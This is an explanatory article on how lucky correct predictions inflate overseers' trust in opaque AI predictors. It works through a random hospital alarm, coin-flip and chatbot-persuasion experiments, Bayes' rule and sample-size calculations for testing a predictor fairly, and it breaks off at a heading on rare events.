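# How lucky outcomes inflate overseers' trust in opaque AI predictions, and how to test a predictor fairly

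## What an overseer can and cannot learn from an opaque system's correct predictions

An opaque predictor is a system whose predictions people can see but whose way of reaching them they cannot usefully inspect. Much of today's AI fits that description, from programs that estimate a hospital patient's risk to the large language models behind chatbots. An overseer is the person who decides whether to act on such a system's predictions, override them or keep using the system. The overseer can judge the system by how its predictions turn out, but some predictions come true by luck, and a system with no skill can produce a steady run of correct ones.

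### An alarm that picks patients at random

A hypothetical hospital alarm covers 1,000 patients, 50 of whom deteriorate, meaning they get sick enough to need urgent treatment. The alarm flags 200 patients as about to deteriorate, but the staff do not know that it chooses them at random.

Because the alarm flags one in five patients at random, it should flag 10 of the 50 who deteriorate and 190 of the 950 who stay stable. The rest of the table follows by subtraction. These numbers are averages, and any particular thousand patients would give slightly different ones.

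| | Patient deteriorates | Patient stays stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm flags the patient | 10 hits | 190 false alarms | 200 |
| Alarm stays silent | 40 missed cases | 760 correct silences | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A hit is a predicted event that happened. A false alarm is a predicted event that did not happen, and a missed case is an event that happened but that the system did not predict. Weather forecasters sort yes-or-no forecasts into these three categories and a fourth, for events that were neither predicted nor happened, according to the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research's online guide to checking forecasts.

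In ten cases, the alarm sounds, a nurse goes to the bed, and the patient does get worse. Each case looks like a rescue, and nothing in it shows that the alarm was right by luck.

An overseer can see that the alarm's correct predictions were luck only by comparing proportions. The base rate, which is how often the event happens in the whole population regardless of any prediction, is 50 in 1,000 here, or 5%. The rate is also 5% among the flagged patients (10 in 200 deteriorate) and among the others (40 in 800). A nurse therefore learns nothing about a patient's risk of deteriorating from hearing that the alarm has flagged them.

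If an alarm flags a random share f of N patients and the base rate is p, it raises N × f flags and can expect N × f × p hits. The expected fraction of flags that are hits is therefore p, whatever the values of N and f. But the expected number of hits rises with f, so a random alarm can score more hits just by flagging more patients. With 1,000 patients and a base rate of 5%, it would score about 20 hits if it flagged 400 patients, and all 50 if it flagged everyone.

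Overall accuracy is no safer a guide. The alarm is right about 770 patients, or 77%: the 10 hits and the 760 patients it correctly did not flag. An alarm that never sounded would be right about 950 patients, or 95%, and would help none of them. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns that the most common outcome dominates the accuracy figure, and for a rare event the most common outcome is that nothing happens. A predictor should therefore be compared with a baseline, a simple rival forecast that it must beat to be useful. Always giving the base rate is one such baseline, and guessing at random is another. Forecasters define skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, which keeps them from getting credit merely because the weather was easy to predict. The alarm flags 200 patients at random, so it has zero skill relative to a lottery that flags the same number.

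A second alarm flags only 20 patients, 10 of whom deteriorate. It produces the same ten rescues and forty missed cases as the first. But half of its flagged patients deteriorate, ten times the base rate, so a nurse has good reason to respond quickly when it sounds. Staff who count only rescues cannot tell the two alarms apart, because the alarms differ only in how many false alarms they produce, 190 for the first and 10 for the second. Ten hits show only that an alarm goes off and is sometimes right. Staff also need to count the false alarms to know whether it is right more often than it is wrong.

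Staff might notice that 19 flags in 20 come to nothing, but a high proportion of false alarms doesn't establish whether an alarm is good either. An alarm that flagged 200 patients and caught 40 of the 50 who deteriorated would be good by most standards, even though it raised 160 false alarms. Deliberate over-warning can be sensible when missing an event would have very serious consequences; the forecasters' example is fog at airports. The overseer therefore needs all four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct non-warnings) and something to compare them with.

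### What opacity takes away

If the overseer could look inside the alarm, they would quickly see that it contains only a random number generator, but opacity prevents this. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) distinguishes two senses of opacity. In the first, a method has so many interacting parts that little can be said about why it behaves as it does. In the second, human limits prevent any person or group from working out which functions, variables and data mattered to a given output. In both cases, the person looking at the output lacks grounds for believing it.

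Publishing the code would not necessarily help, because the person inspecting it has to be able to judge what they see. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a small decision tree. Anyone can follow it branch by branch, but if the task needs expert knowledge, a lay user still gains no reason to trust it, because they don't know what good reasoning about that task looks like. Even developers often find the behaviour of general-purpose AI models hard to predict, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly.

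Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this text is not enough by itself to explain an answer, because it can differ from the computation that produced the answer. They imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the text would look for the wrong fault. Barez and colleagues would keep the written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but would want a separate check before anyone treats it as an explanation. Similarly, if software on the ward printed "rising pulse, falling blood pressure" beside every one of the random alarm's 200 flags, the alarm would be just as opaque and probably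 more persuasive.

That leaves evidence from outside the system, most of which is outcomes. Durán holds that reliability is more than a track record because it is a propensity to give true outputs over a suitable range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. People trust a microscope partly because its makers built and calibrated it by the laws of optics, and because a trained community can accept or reject what an observer reports seeing through it. An overseer can similarly ask who built an alarm, what information it takes in, and how it did in other hospitals. The second question would immediately rule out the random alarm. The answers are also useful when they favor a system, but they concern the system in general. A predictor with good answers to all three questions may still do badly with this hospital's patients, and only outcomes for those patients can show whether it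 does.

However, outcomes are only as informative as the test that collects them. Jacovi and Miller argue that trust based on a system's outward behaviour is ultimately trust in the evaluation, and that a system should be able to pass a trustworthy evaluation only if it has the ability being tested. A test that can be passed with ten rescues in a thousand patients doesn't meet this standard, because random picks would pass it too.

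### Trust, reliance and being right by accident

Trust is the overseer's belief that the system is accurate, and reliance is how far the overseer acts on its output. The two usually move together, but they don't always. A night nurse may think an alarm worthless and still attend every flag because hospital rules require it, while a doctor may think it excellent but ignore it for lack of time. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See from the early 2000s, draws the distinction more finely, as a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. It classes trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and workload, time pressure and self-confidence can interfere along the way.

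People can trust a system more or less than its capabilities warrant. Lee and See give an example of each error. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Researchers who study people working with AI increasingly measure behaviour, counting case by case what people did with the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes a usage in which over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is telling the two apart and acting accordingly. These definitions work for an experiment in which the adviser has some skill, but they give an odd result for the random alarm. A nurse who sensibly ignored every flag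 would be marked down for under-reliance ten times, once for each hit, although no flag had given any reason to treat that patient differently from the rest. The definitions depend on whether the advice came true, which is a separate question from whether it was right to follow it.

Trust can likewise pay off without having good grounds. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted when the system's actual capability causes it, and they propose testing this by changing the capability and seeing whether the trust changes too. Suppose a fault overnight turns the hospital's selective alarm, which flags 20 patients and is right about half of them, into the random one. The rescues continue at ten per thousand patients, so staff whose trust rests on the rescues will go on trusting the alarm, with no means of noticing that it no longer deserves their trust. Their trust was therefore unwarranted all along,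 even in the months when the alarm deserved it and nobody was harmed by relying on it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction (2023)* also allows that trust can match what a system is worth without being warranted.

Bad luck can also make a good system look unreliable. The selective alarm's first three flags will all be false alarms about one time in eight, and a ward that switched it off at that point would be making the same mistake of judging a system by a few chance outcomes.

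### Three ways to overrate the alarm

Overseers mistake luck for skill when they credit a predictor with hits that chance would have produced anyway. The ward's staff make this mistake if they treat the ten rescues as evidence that the alarm can predict, without asking how many rescues random alarms would have led to.

Reinterpreting an outcome means deciding after the event that it matches what the system predicted. For example, a system flags a patient as likely to deteriorate, and the patient runs a slight fever and recovers. If someone then calls the fever a deterioration caught early, they count a false alarm as a correct prediction.

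People who remember successes selectively recall the hits but tend to forget the false alarms and missed cases. For example, they retell the story of the night the alarm sounded just before a collapse and rarely mention the 190 visits that turned up nothing.

These errors compound. Suppose the staff count 20 of the 190 false alarms as early catches, but don't apply the same leniency to patients without a flag. The alarm now appears to have 30 hits in 200 flags, or 15%. If they also forget half of the remaining 170 false alarms, they remember 30 hits in 115 flags, or about 26%. That is five times the base rate, even though the alarm still flags patients at random and nobody has lied.

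### The overseer's task

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text of the EU's AI Act as of July 2026, people who oversee systems that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties are not yet in force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives their starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. Article 14 prescribes no method for finding out whether a system is any good, and the power to override it is of limited use to an overseer who cannot tell.

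To test a predictor fairly, the overseer first computes how many hits a system with no skill would score with the same number of flags. For the alarm, that is ten hits. The overseer then writes down what will count as correct, for instance transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of the flag. This must happen before anyone knows an outcome, or slight fevers will end up counted as hits. The overseer then records every prediction, including each time the system does not flag a patient, because all 40 missed cases are among the 800 patients the alarm did not flag.

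An overseer can score a complete record against a baseline. If the system gives probabilities instead of plain flags, the overseer can also score calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The overseer then needs to check whether the predictions influenced any of the outcomes. If a nurse responds to a correct flag and prevents the deterioration, the record will show a false alarm.

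The overseer needs to test the staff as well as the predictor, because people are prone to automation bias, which is following automated advice against evidence they have or could easily get. A hospital cannot count on staff to catch errors that nobody has ever seen them catch. The last step is a trial on live patients, in which the system makes predictions that the people treating those patients do not see. The trial comes last because, without the chance figure, the written rule and the full record, it would only produce more rescue stories.

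## How seeing correct predictions changes an observer's trust

People who see a run of correct predictions tend to start trusting the predictor, even when they have good reason to think the run was luck. Some of the clearest evidence comes from coin flips, because almost everyone knows that nobody can forecast a fair coin.

### Paying to see a coin-flip prediction

*Would you pay for transparently useless advice?* (Powdthavee and Riyanto, 2014) reports an experiment with 378 students in Thailand and Singapore. Each student received tokens and five sealed envelopes, each containing a prediction for one of five upcoming coin flips. Before each flip, the student had to bet at least 10 tokens on heads or tails. A correct bet paid double and a wrong one lost the stake. For a fee of 10 tokens, the student could open that round's envelope before betting. Students who did not pay opened it for free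 just after the flip, so everyone could see whether the prediction was correct.

The researchers took care to make it obvious that the coin was fair. Students supplied the coins, a volunteer flipped each one in front of the room, and both the coin and the volunteer changed during the session. Nobody told the students who had written the predictions, or how. A student who believes the coin is fair has no reason to pay for a prediction, because it can't improve a bet on the flip.

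The researchers assigned the predictions so that at least one student was bound to see five correct ones in a row. In the first round, half the envelopes contained a prediction of heads and half tails, so about half the students got a correct prediction whichever way the coin fell. Within each half, the researchers split the second predictions evenly between heads and tails, and they kept dividing the groups this way through the fifth round. Of the 378 students, 191 saw a correct first prediction, 92 saw two in a row, 48 saw three and 23 saw four. The British magician Derren Brown had demonstrated the same trick on television in 2008, when he gave one person six winning horse-racing tips in a row.

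Fifty-five students bought the first prediction, before they had any record to judge by. Powdthavee and Riyanto analysed them separately because it was unclear whether these students had misunderstood the set-up or already believed that coins are predictable. Among the other 323, about 9% of those who had seen one correct prediction bought the next. The share rose with each further correct prediction, reaching 43% among those who had seen four. Only about 1% to 4% of students who had seen a mix of right and wrong predictions bought. After four wrong predictions in a row, 17% bought, which makes some sense because predictions that are always wrong would be as useful as ones that are always right.

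The 43% comes from at most 23 students who had seen four correct predictions, so one student's choice could change it by four percentage points or more. The evidence for the upward trend is stronger. Powdthavee and Riyanto estimated that, compared with a mixed record, a perfect one raised the chance of buying by 15 percentage points after two predictions, 21 after three and 27 after four.

Most buyers then bet on the outcome predicted in the envelope (21 of 29 did so in the last round), and over the last three rounds they staked roughly 27% to 51% more than non-buyers, so they probably weren't just curious. When the researchers asked the Singapore students for their reasons, those who had seen four correct predictions mostly cited that record; one wrote, "The past predictions were correct." Students who did well on a probability test reacted to an unbroken run of correct predictions about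 as much as those who did badly.

The students expected a run of heads to end but a run of correct predictions in the envelopes to continue. After a run of heads, they were 28 to 31 percentage points less likely to bet on heads again, an error known as the gambler's fallacy. Psychologists call the opposite belief, that a run will continue, the hot hand. Powdthavee and Riyanto suggest that people are quick to sense a hidden agent behind an unlikely event, and a string of correct predictions looks more like someone's work than a string of heads does.

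### Explaining the trick

The coin was plainly random, but the students could not see where the predictions came from. After four correct ones, a student might reasonably suspect that the experimenters knew a trick, and Powdthavee and Riyanto concede that they cannot rule this out. Even a slight suspicion matters. Suppose a student starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the envelopes are somehow always right. Luck alone produces four correct predictions one time in 16, so after seeing four the student should raise that 1% to

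0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/16) ≈ 0.14, or 14%.

Following the envelope would then gain the student 14% of the stake on average. Paying the 10-token fee could therefore have been sensible, but only for students who planned to bet more than about 72 tokens.

In *When Transparency Fails*, Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) repeated the experiment with 750 students in Singapore. Before the first bet, the researchers showed some of the students a diagram of how they had split the predictions between heads and tails. After four correct predictions, 36.3% of the students who had not seen the diagram bought the last prediction, compared with 16% of those who had.

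Powdthavee and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that explaining the process weakens belief in the predictions. Only 44 of the 750 students saw four correct predictions, and they were spread over four versions of the experiment. The two percentages fit about four buyers out of eleven and two out of twelve. The researchers estimate that the diagram reduced the effect of a perfect run in the last round by 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 18, so the true reduction could easily be zero. Results from earlier in the session were mixed. After three correct predictions, 27.3% of the students without the diagram bought the next one, compared with 12% of those with it, a gap that could also be due to chance. But two correct predictions raised the probability of buying by about 19 percentage points among students who had seen the diagram and 16 among those who had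 not.

In the other two versions, the 10 tokens went to the charity CARE International instead of the experimenters. After four correct predictions, 90% of the students without the diagram donated in exchange for the last prediction, compared with 45.5% of those with the diagram. Across the experiment, students who paid or donated usually followed the prediction when they bet, and they bet more, which suggests that the donations didn't come only from a generous mood after a lucky run. The researchers suspect that some students hoped a good deed would keep their luck going.

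### When a record is good evidence

Some doctors, forecasters and computer programs predict better than others, and people learn which ones largely from their records. Changing one's trust in a predictor because of its record is an error only if the change is larger than the record justifies.

Suppose a ward has bought one of the two hospital alarms but does not know which. Only 5% of the random alarm's flags are hits, compared with half of the selective alarm's, so a flag is ten times as likely to be a hit if it comes from the selective alarm. Staff who initially thought the two alarms equally likely should be 91% sure after one hit that they have the selective one. A false alarm is weaker evidence for the random alarm, because 95% of the random alarm's flags are false, compared with 50% of the selective alarm's. Four false alarms after the hit would bring the staff down to 43%. Staff can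 therefore learn a lot from a few cases if they follow up every flag, but they learn nothing if they hear only about the rescues, because rescues are equally common with both alarms.

Collins raises a similar objection to an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which participants saw an unrepresentatively accurate sample of an AI's predictions. Collins argues that, given this sample, it was reasonable for them to follow the AI's advice afterwards. On this view, the sample was at fault, and warning participants about their own biases would not have helped much. The objection does not apply to the coin-flip students who had seen the diagram, because they knew exactly how their perfect record arose.

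In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) measured how much people's reactions depend on who they think is predicting. They recruited 900 people online and analysed 810 of them, after dropping the fastest and slowest. Every participant saw the same 24 records, each a row of eight successes and failures, and decided for each record whether to count on the ninth outcome being a success. One group was told that the records showed an AI model's predictions of share prices, and another that they showed a person's. A third group was told that the records came from dice rolls, where a roll succeeded if it beat a fixed number that the participants did not know.

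The researchers paired each mostly successful record with a copy in which successes and failures were swapped. They measured a participant's reaction as how much more often the participant counted on a success after the good records than after the bad ones. Someone who ignored the record would score 0, and someone who always followed it would score 1. The average was 0.560 for AI, 0.608 for humans and 0.296 for dice. The averages for AI and humans were both much higher than for dice, but the difference between AI and humans is uncertain. It was not significant when the researchers compared participants' averages, but it was significant in a model that used every decision. People told that an AI was predicting counted on a success a little over 20% of the time after a bad record and about 80% after a good one.

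Herold and colleagues deliberately did not ask whether these reactions were correct, but the correct reaction can be roughly calculated for the dice. If the hidden number to beat is equally likely to be anything from one to six, the next roll has about a 70% chance of success after a record of six successes in eight, and about a 30% chance after two in eight. A participant who wanted to win the bonus should therefore always have counted on success after the first record and never after the second, which is a reaction of 1. The dice group's reaction was 0.296, which is much too small. They seem to have assumed that past rolls were irrelevant because these were dice, although the rolls gave them evidence about the hidden number.

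It is harder to say whether people overreacted to the AI. Share prices over a single day are close to unpredictable, so a good record of predicting them probably owes more to luck than to skill. But the participants had only a yes-or-no choice, and even a faint sign of skill would justify following the record. The comparison does show that people take a record much more seriously when they think a forecaster produced it, and that they treat an AI as a forecaster. Hospital ward staff would probably dismiss a lucky week from an alarm they knew picked patients at random, but would see the same week as evidence of skill if they thought of the alarm as an AI.

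### Judging advice by how the case ended

Outcome bias is judging a decision or piece of advice by its outcome instead of by how good it was at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with medical decisions and gambles. People rated the same decision as worse when it happened to end badly, even though the odds had been the same.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked whether the same thing happens to trust in automation. They imagined a clinical program that wrongly tells two patients they are at very low risk of colon cancer. One patient gets a colonoscopy anyway, and doctors find and remove the dangerous growths, while the other skips it and develops cancer. The program made the same mistake about both patients, but the second mistake may well reduce trust in the program more.

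In their experiment, 75 people looked at 150 pictures and then took a memory test with 40 questions. Each question showed two pictures, and the participant picked the one they remembered. A program then recommended left or right, and the participant gave a final answer. After learning whether that answer was correct, they rated their trust in the program on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 100. The program was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. These were the average changes in trust after a single question:

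| Person's first answer | Program's advice | Person's final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

After wrong advice, trust in the program fell by 5.0 points when the person ended up with the wrong answer and by 3.7 when they ended up with the right one. Yang and colleagues interpret this difference as outcome bias, with people partly forgiving an error that did no harm. The comparison is less clean than Baron and Hershey's, in which chance helped decide the outcome. Here, the people who ended up wrong had followed the bad advice, and those who ended up right had ignored it. Someone who gives up a correct answer on a program's advice has an extra reason to be annoyed with the program.

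The results showed no clear sign of outcome bias when the advice was right. A correct recommendation received 1.9 points if the person took it and 1.6 if they stuck with their own wrong answer, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Trust did depend on whether the person had needed the help. Correct advice raised it by 1.9 points when the person's own first answer had been wrong, but by only 1.2 when it had been right. This difference makes more sense if people were judging how useful the program was rather than how accurate it was. The program was equally right in both cases, but a program that is right only when its user is right adds nothing. On the ward, a nurse who had missed the warning signs would probably give the alarm more credit for a hit than a nurse who was already at the bedside, even if the alarm was the random one.

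### Advice that nobody checks

Chatbot users often never learn whether an answer was right, unlike participants in the coin-flip and memory experiments, who learned the truth within moments. Users tend to ask about things they don't know, and the consequences of bad career or diet advice may take years to appear and may never be traced to the advice.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how the accuracy of an AI's earlier advice affects people's trust in it. In the first of their four experiments, students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and scored about as well as chance. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct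 answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, and the researchers recorded how many students switched to the model's side.

In this first experiment, the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the always-right model persuaded 95% of them, the half-right model 80% and the always-wrong model 61%. The second experiment was the same except that nobody saw the correct answers. The three models persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% in the fifth conversation, so four earlier wrong answers had made little difference to how persuasive a model was.

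Those figures are so high partly because the students had been unsure about the fifth question. The third experiment used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so switching always meant giving up a right answer. It also randomly assigned students to see the correct answers or not. Among those who saw them, the always-right model persuaded 67% and the always-wrong model 21%. Among those who did not, the figures were 38% and 48%. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so it doesn't mean that people prefer a bad adviser, but the students who didn't see the answers clearly had not learned to avoid one.

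The students had some ability to recognize bad arguments. In the first conversation of the second experiment, before the model had any record, it changed 88% of minds when it argued for the right answer and 54% when it argued for the wrong one. The students had felt sure of themselves on these questions. At the end, they trusted the always-wrong model slightly less than the always-right one, rating it as mistaken more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed the two equally often on the last question.

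Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in a model started high and fell when they saw evidence of mistakes. They had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the model proved itself. In the fourth experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 and showed everyone the correct answers, the model won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation. After four correct answers it won 90%, a rise small enough to be chance. A comparison that better accounted for how often the model was arguing for the truth showed a rise from 74% to 90%, which is of borderline statistical significance. People seem to trust a chatbot from the first message, whereas the coin-flip students needed to see a run of successes because hardly any of them believed in the envelopes at the start.

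The conversations were short, and the model was instructed to persuade, whereas an ordinary assistant does not try to win every argument. The participants in the first three experiments were all undergraduates. But the researchers warned them that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically. In the second experiment, the warning did not help them tell a good adviser from a bad one.

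With no answers to check against, people can still compare a system's output with their own opinion. Lu and Yin found in 2021 that people with little feedback judge a model's overall reliability by how often it agrees with them, according to a summary by Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. How well this works depends on the person. Suppose that on two-option questions a person is right with probability a and the AI with probability b, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The two will agree with probability

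ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

A person who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90%-accurate AI on 74% of questions and with a coin-flipping AI on 50%, so agreement is a fair guide to an AI's accuracy. A person who is right half the time will agree with every AI on half the questions, so agreement can't help them distinguish good AIs from bad ones. A person who is right 30% of the time will agree with the 90%-accurate AI on only 34% of questions and with the coin-flipping AI on 50%, so agreement misleads them into preferring the coin-flipping AI.

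The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were right about half the time, so the model's agreement with them could not have helped them judge its accuracy. The researchers had also arranged for the model to agree with each student in exactly two of the first four conversations. Agreement is more informative for an experienced nurse, whose own judgment of which patients look ill is somewhat reliable. But the overseer may have bought the system for the cases that people find hard, and in those cases agreement is a poor guide to whether a prediction is correct.

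### How feedback and visible errors reduce trust

People therefore need to see the outcomes, but seeing them does not guarantee that they will use the advice well. Ahn and colleagues had 1,511 people predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants first estimated the probability, next saw the prediction of a program that was right about 79% of the time, and then could revise their estimate. Some saw an explanation of the prediction, some learned afterwards what the couple had decided, and some got both or neither.

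The researchers measured reliance with a score called the weight of advice:

(first answer − final answer) ÷ (first answer − AI's answer).

A person who starts at 40%, sees the AI's prediction of 60% and settles on 50% scores 0.5. Moving to 60% scores 1. Moving to 70% scores 1.5, which the researchers call overshooting, and dropping to 30% scores −0.5, which they call contradicting the AI.

Learning the outcomes increased people's reliance on the AI more, and more consistently, than explanations did. However, their accuracy improved only modestly in one of the two experiments and not significantly in the other. One reason accuracy improved so little is that learning the outcomes pushed people to extremes. Overshooting rose from 8.48% of answers to 21.34%, and contradicting the AI rose from 3.17% to 6.57%. People who had followed the AI and then learned that their own first guess was better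 tended to go against its prediction for the next couple. But one couple's decision is very weak evidence of whether 60% was a good forecast, because events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance still fail to happen four times in ten.

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had seen an algorithm make errors often preferred a human forecaster, even one who was less accurate. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite preference when people saw the algorithm as competent or the task as objective.

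Recent results support both. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants got advice from another person instead of the language model. In the final disagreement, the model persuaded 90% of participants when its record was perfect and 55% when its record was half wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Visible mistakes reduced trust in the AI far more, but the AI with the half-wrong record still persuaded about as many people as the human advisers with perfect ones. Herold and colleagues also found little sign of a general dislike of AI. At the end of their experiment, participants chose between an AI and a human for one more record to judge, and more than three-quarters of those who had been judging human forecasters switched to the AI.

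Trust also falls more after a failure than it rises after a success. In the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by between 3.7 and 5.0 points, while a right one raised it by between 1.2 and 1.9. The program had to be right about three times to make up for one mistake. Lee and Moray found a similar pattern in 1992 in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators' trust in an automatic pump grew slowly and dropped sharply after each of two faults.

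This could lower staff's trust in a good hospital alarm, such as the selective one, half of whose 20 flags are false. If trust rose by 1.2 points for each hit and fell by 3.7 for each false alarm, as in the rows of the table where the person was right throughout, it would drop by 25 points over those 20 flags. Those figures come from a picture-memory test, so the actual drop in a hospital could be quite different. But staff who attend every flag see the false alarms, and they could easily come to think too little of the alarm, while a manager who hears only about the rescues thinks it is excellent.

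## Working out how many correct predictions luck would produce

Before trusting a system more because of its good record, an overseer can work out in a few minutes how likely it is that luck produced the record. The answer depends on how common good systems are, how often a good system is right, and how often a system with no skill would be right by chance.

### How far a run of hits should change an overseer's mind

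Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the system is good ÷ chance of the evidence if it is guessing).

Suppose a hospital is considering many systems that answer yes-or-no questions. One percent of them are good, meaning they are right 90% of the time, and the rest guess and are right half the time. Before any test, the odds that a given system is good are 1 to 99. Each correct prediction multiplies those odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. Five in a row multiply them by 1.8⁵, or about 18.9, so the odds become 18.9 to 99 and the chance that the system is good is 18.9 ÷ 117.9, or 16%. Ten in a row multiply the original odds by about 357 and raise the chance to 78%.

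| Correct predictions in a row | How often a guessing system does this | Chance the system is good, if good ones are right 90% of the time | Same, if good ones are right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 16% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 78% | 6% |
| 13 | 1 in 8,192 | 95% | 10% |

The last column is much lower because a system that is right 60% of the time, like a guesser, seldom gets ten in a row, so a perfect run does little to distinguish the two. Each mistake divides the odds that a system is good by five, because a system that is right 90% of the time makes a mistake one time in ten and a guesser one time in two. Nine correct predictions out of ten leave only a 29% chance that the system is good.

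The starting figure of 1% is invented, and a real overseer has to estimate it. If one system in ten were good, five correct predictions in a row would raise the chance that a system is good to 68% instead of 16%. So an overseer who knows that a system did well in other hospitals can reasonably trust it after a shorter record than an overseer who knows nothing about where it came from.

Most people don't do this calculation, and their intuitions about small samples are poor. In 1971, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the mistaken belief that even a small sample will closely resemble the population it comes from, which they called the law of small numbers. Someone who believes this expects a guesser to be wrong about as often in a few predictions as in many. After five correct predictions in a row, they conclude too quickly that the system is not guessing.

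In an extreme version of the belief, someone pictures a guesser's answers as tickets drawn from a box of ten, five right and five wrong, without putting any back. They think a guesser gets five right in a row one time in 252, when the true figure is one in 32. They picture a good system as a box with nine right tickets and one wrong, which gives five right in a row half the time. After five correct predictions, they would therefore multiply the odds that a system is good by 126 instead of 18.9, and be 56% sure it is good instead of 16%. The same belief may explain why the students in the coin-flip experiment bet against a run of heads but paid for predictions that had been right several times running.

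Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found that participants paid for accurate judgments still overestimated how often short series of coin flips come out balanced. With large samples, they underestimated how reliably the results settle near the true average. An overseer with the same biases would overestimate how much ten predictions show about a predictor's accuracy and underestimate how much a thousand show.

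### What ten straight hits leave open

A record can be good enough to rule out guessing and still say little about how often the system is wrong. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n correct predictions in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten predictions, the bound is 26%. A system that is wrong about one time in four will still get ten right in a row one time in twenty. The bound does not mean that the error rate has a 95% chance of being below 26%. That claim would need a starting belief about error rates, as in the Bayes calculation.

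A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer for longer records. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − e is close to −e when e is small, so the equation reduces to e ≈ 3 ÷ n. The bound is 3% after 100 predictions with no errors and 1% after 300. For ten predictions the shortcut gives 30%, which is slightly too high. A single error changes the 3 to about 4.7, so a vendor who wants to claim an error rate below 1% needs about 300 predictions with no errors or about 470 with one.

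### How many predictions it takes to detect skill

Most useful systems make mistakes, so an overseer usually has to judge a mixed record. The standard approach is to set the number of predictions and the pass mark in advance. Testers commonly choose them so that a guesser would pass only 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test) and a system with a stated level of skill would pass 80% of the time (80% power).

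A guesser gets n ÷ 2 right on average, and a system with accuracy p gets n × p. To meet both requirements, the pass mark has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the guesser's average and 0.842 below the skilled system's. These are the distances beyond which 5% and 20% of a bell curve lie. Setting the gap between the two averages equal to the sum of those distances gives

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]².

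| True accuracy | Predictions needed | Approximate pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37 | 24 |
| 60% | 153 | 87 |
| 55% | 617 | 329 |

Halving a system's advantage over guessing roughly quadruples the number of predictions needed. A system that is right 60% of the time would still fail this test one time in five, so a failure is weak evidence that a system has no skill. A failure after only 37 predictions would be even weaker evidence. The number of predictions has to stay fixed, because an overseer who checks the score every day and stops when it looks good will pass far more than 5% of guessers, unless they use a test designed for repeated checks.

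These figures also assume that the cases are independent, meaning that being right about one makes the system no more likely to be right about the next. Hospital predictions often break this assumption. If an alarm reassesses the same patient every hour and is right at noon, it will probably be right at one o'clock for the same reason. With m predictions per patient and a correlation of r between their results, n predictions carry about as much information as

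n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. Suppose 153 predictions come from 17 patients, nine for each, with a correlation of 0.5. They are worth about 31 independent predictions, which is too few to detect even 70% accuracy reliably. If each patient's nine results always agreed, they would be worth only 17. A flu outbreak can link the results of different patients in a similar way, and a rising market can do so for different shares.

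### Rare events

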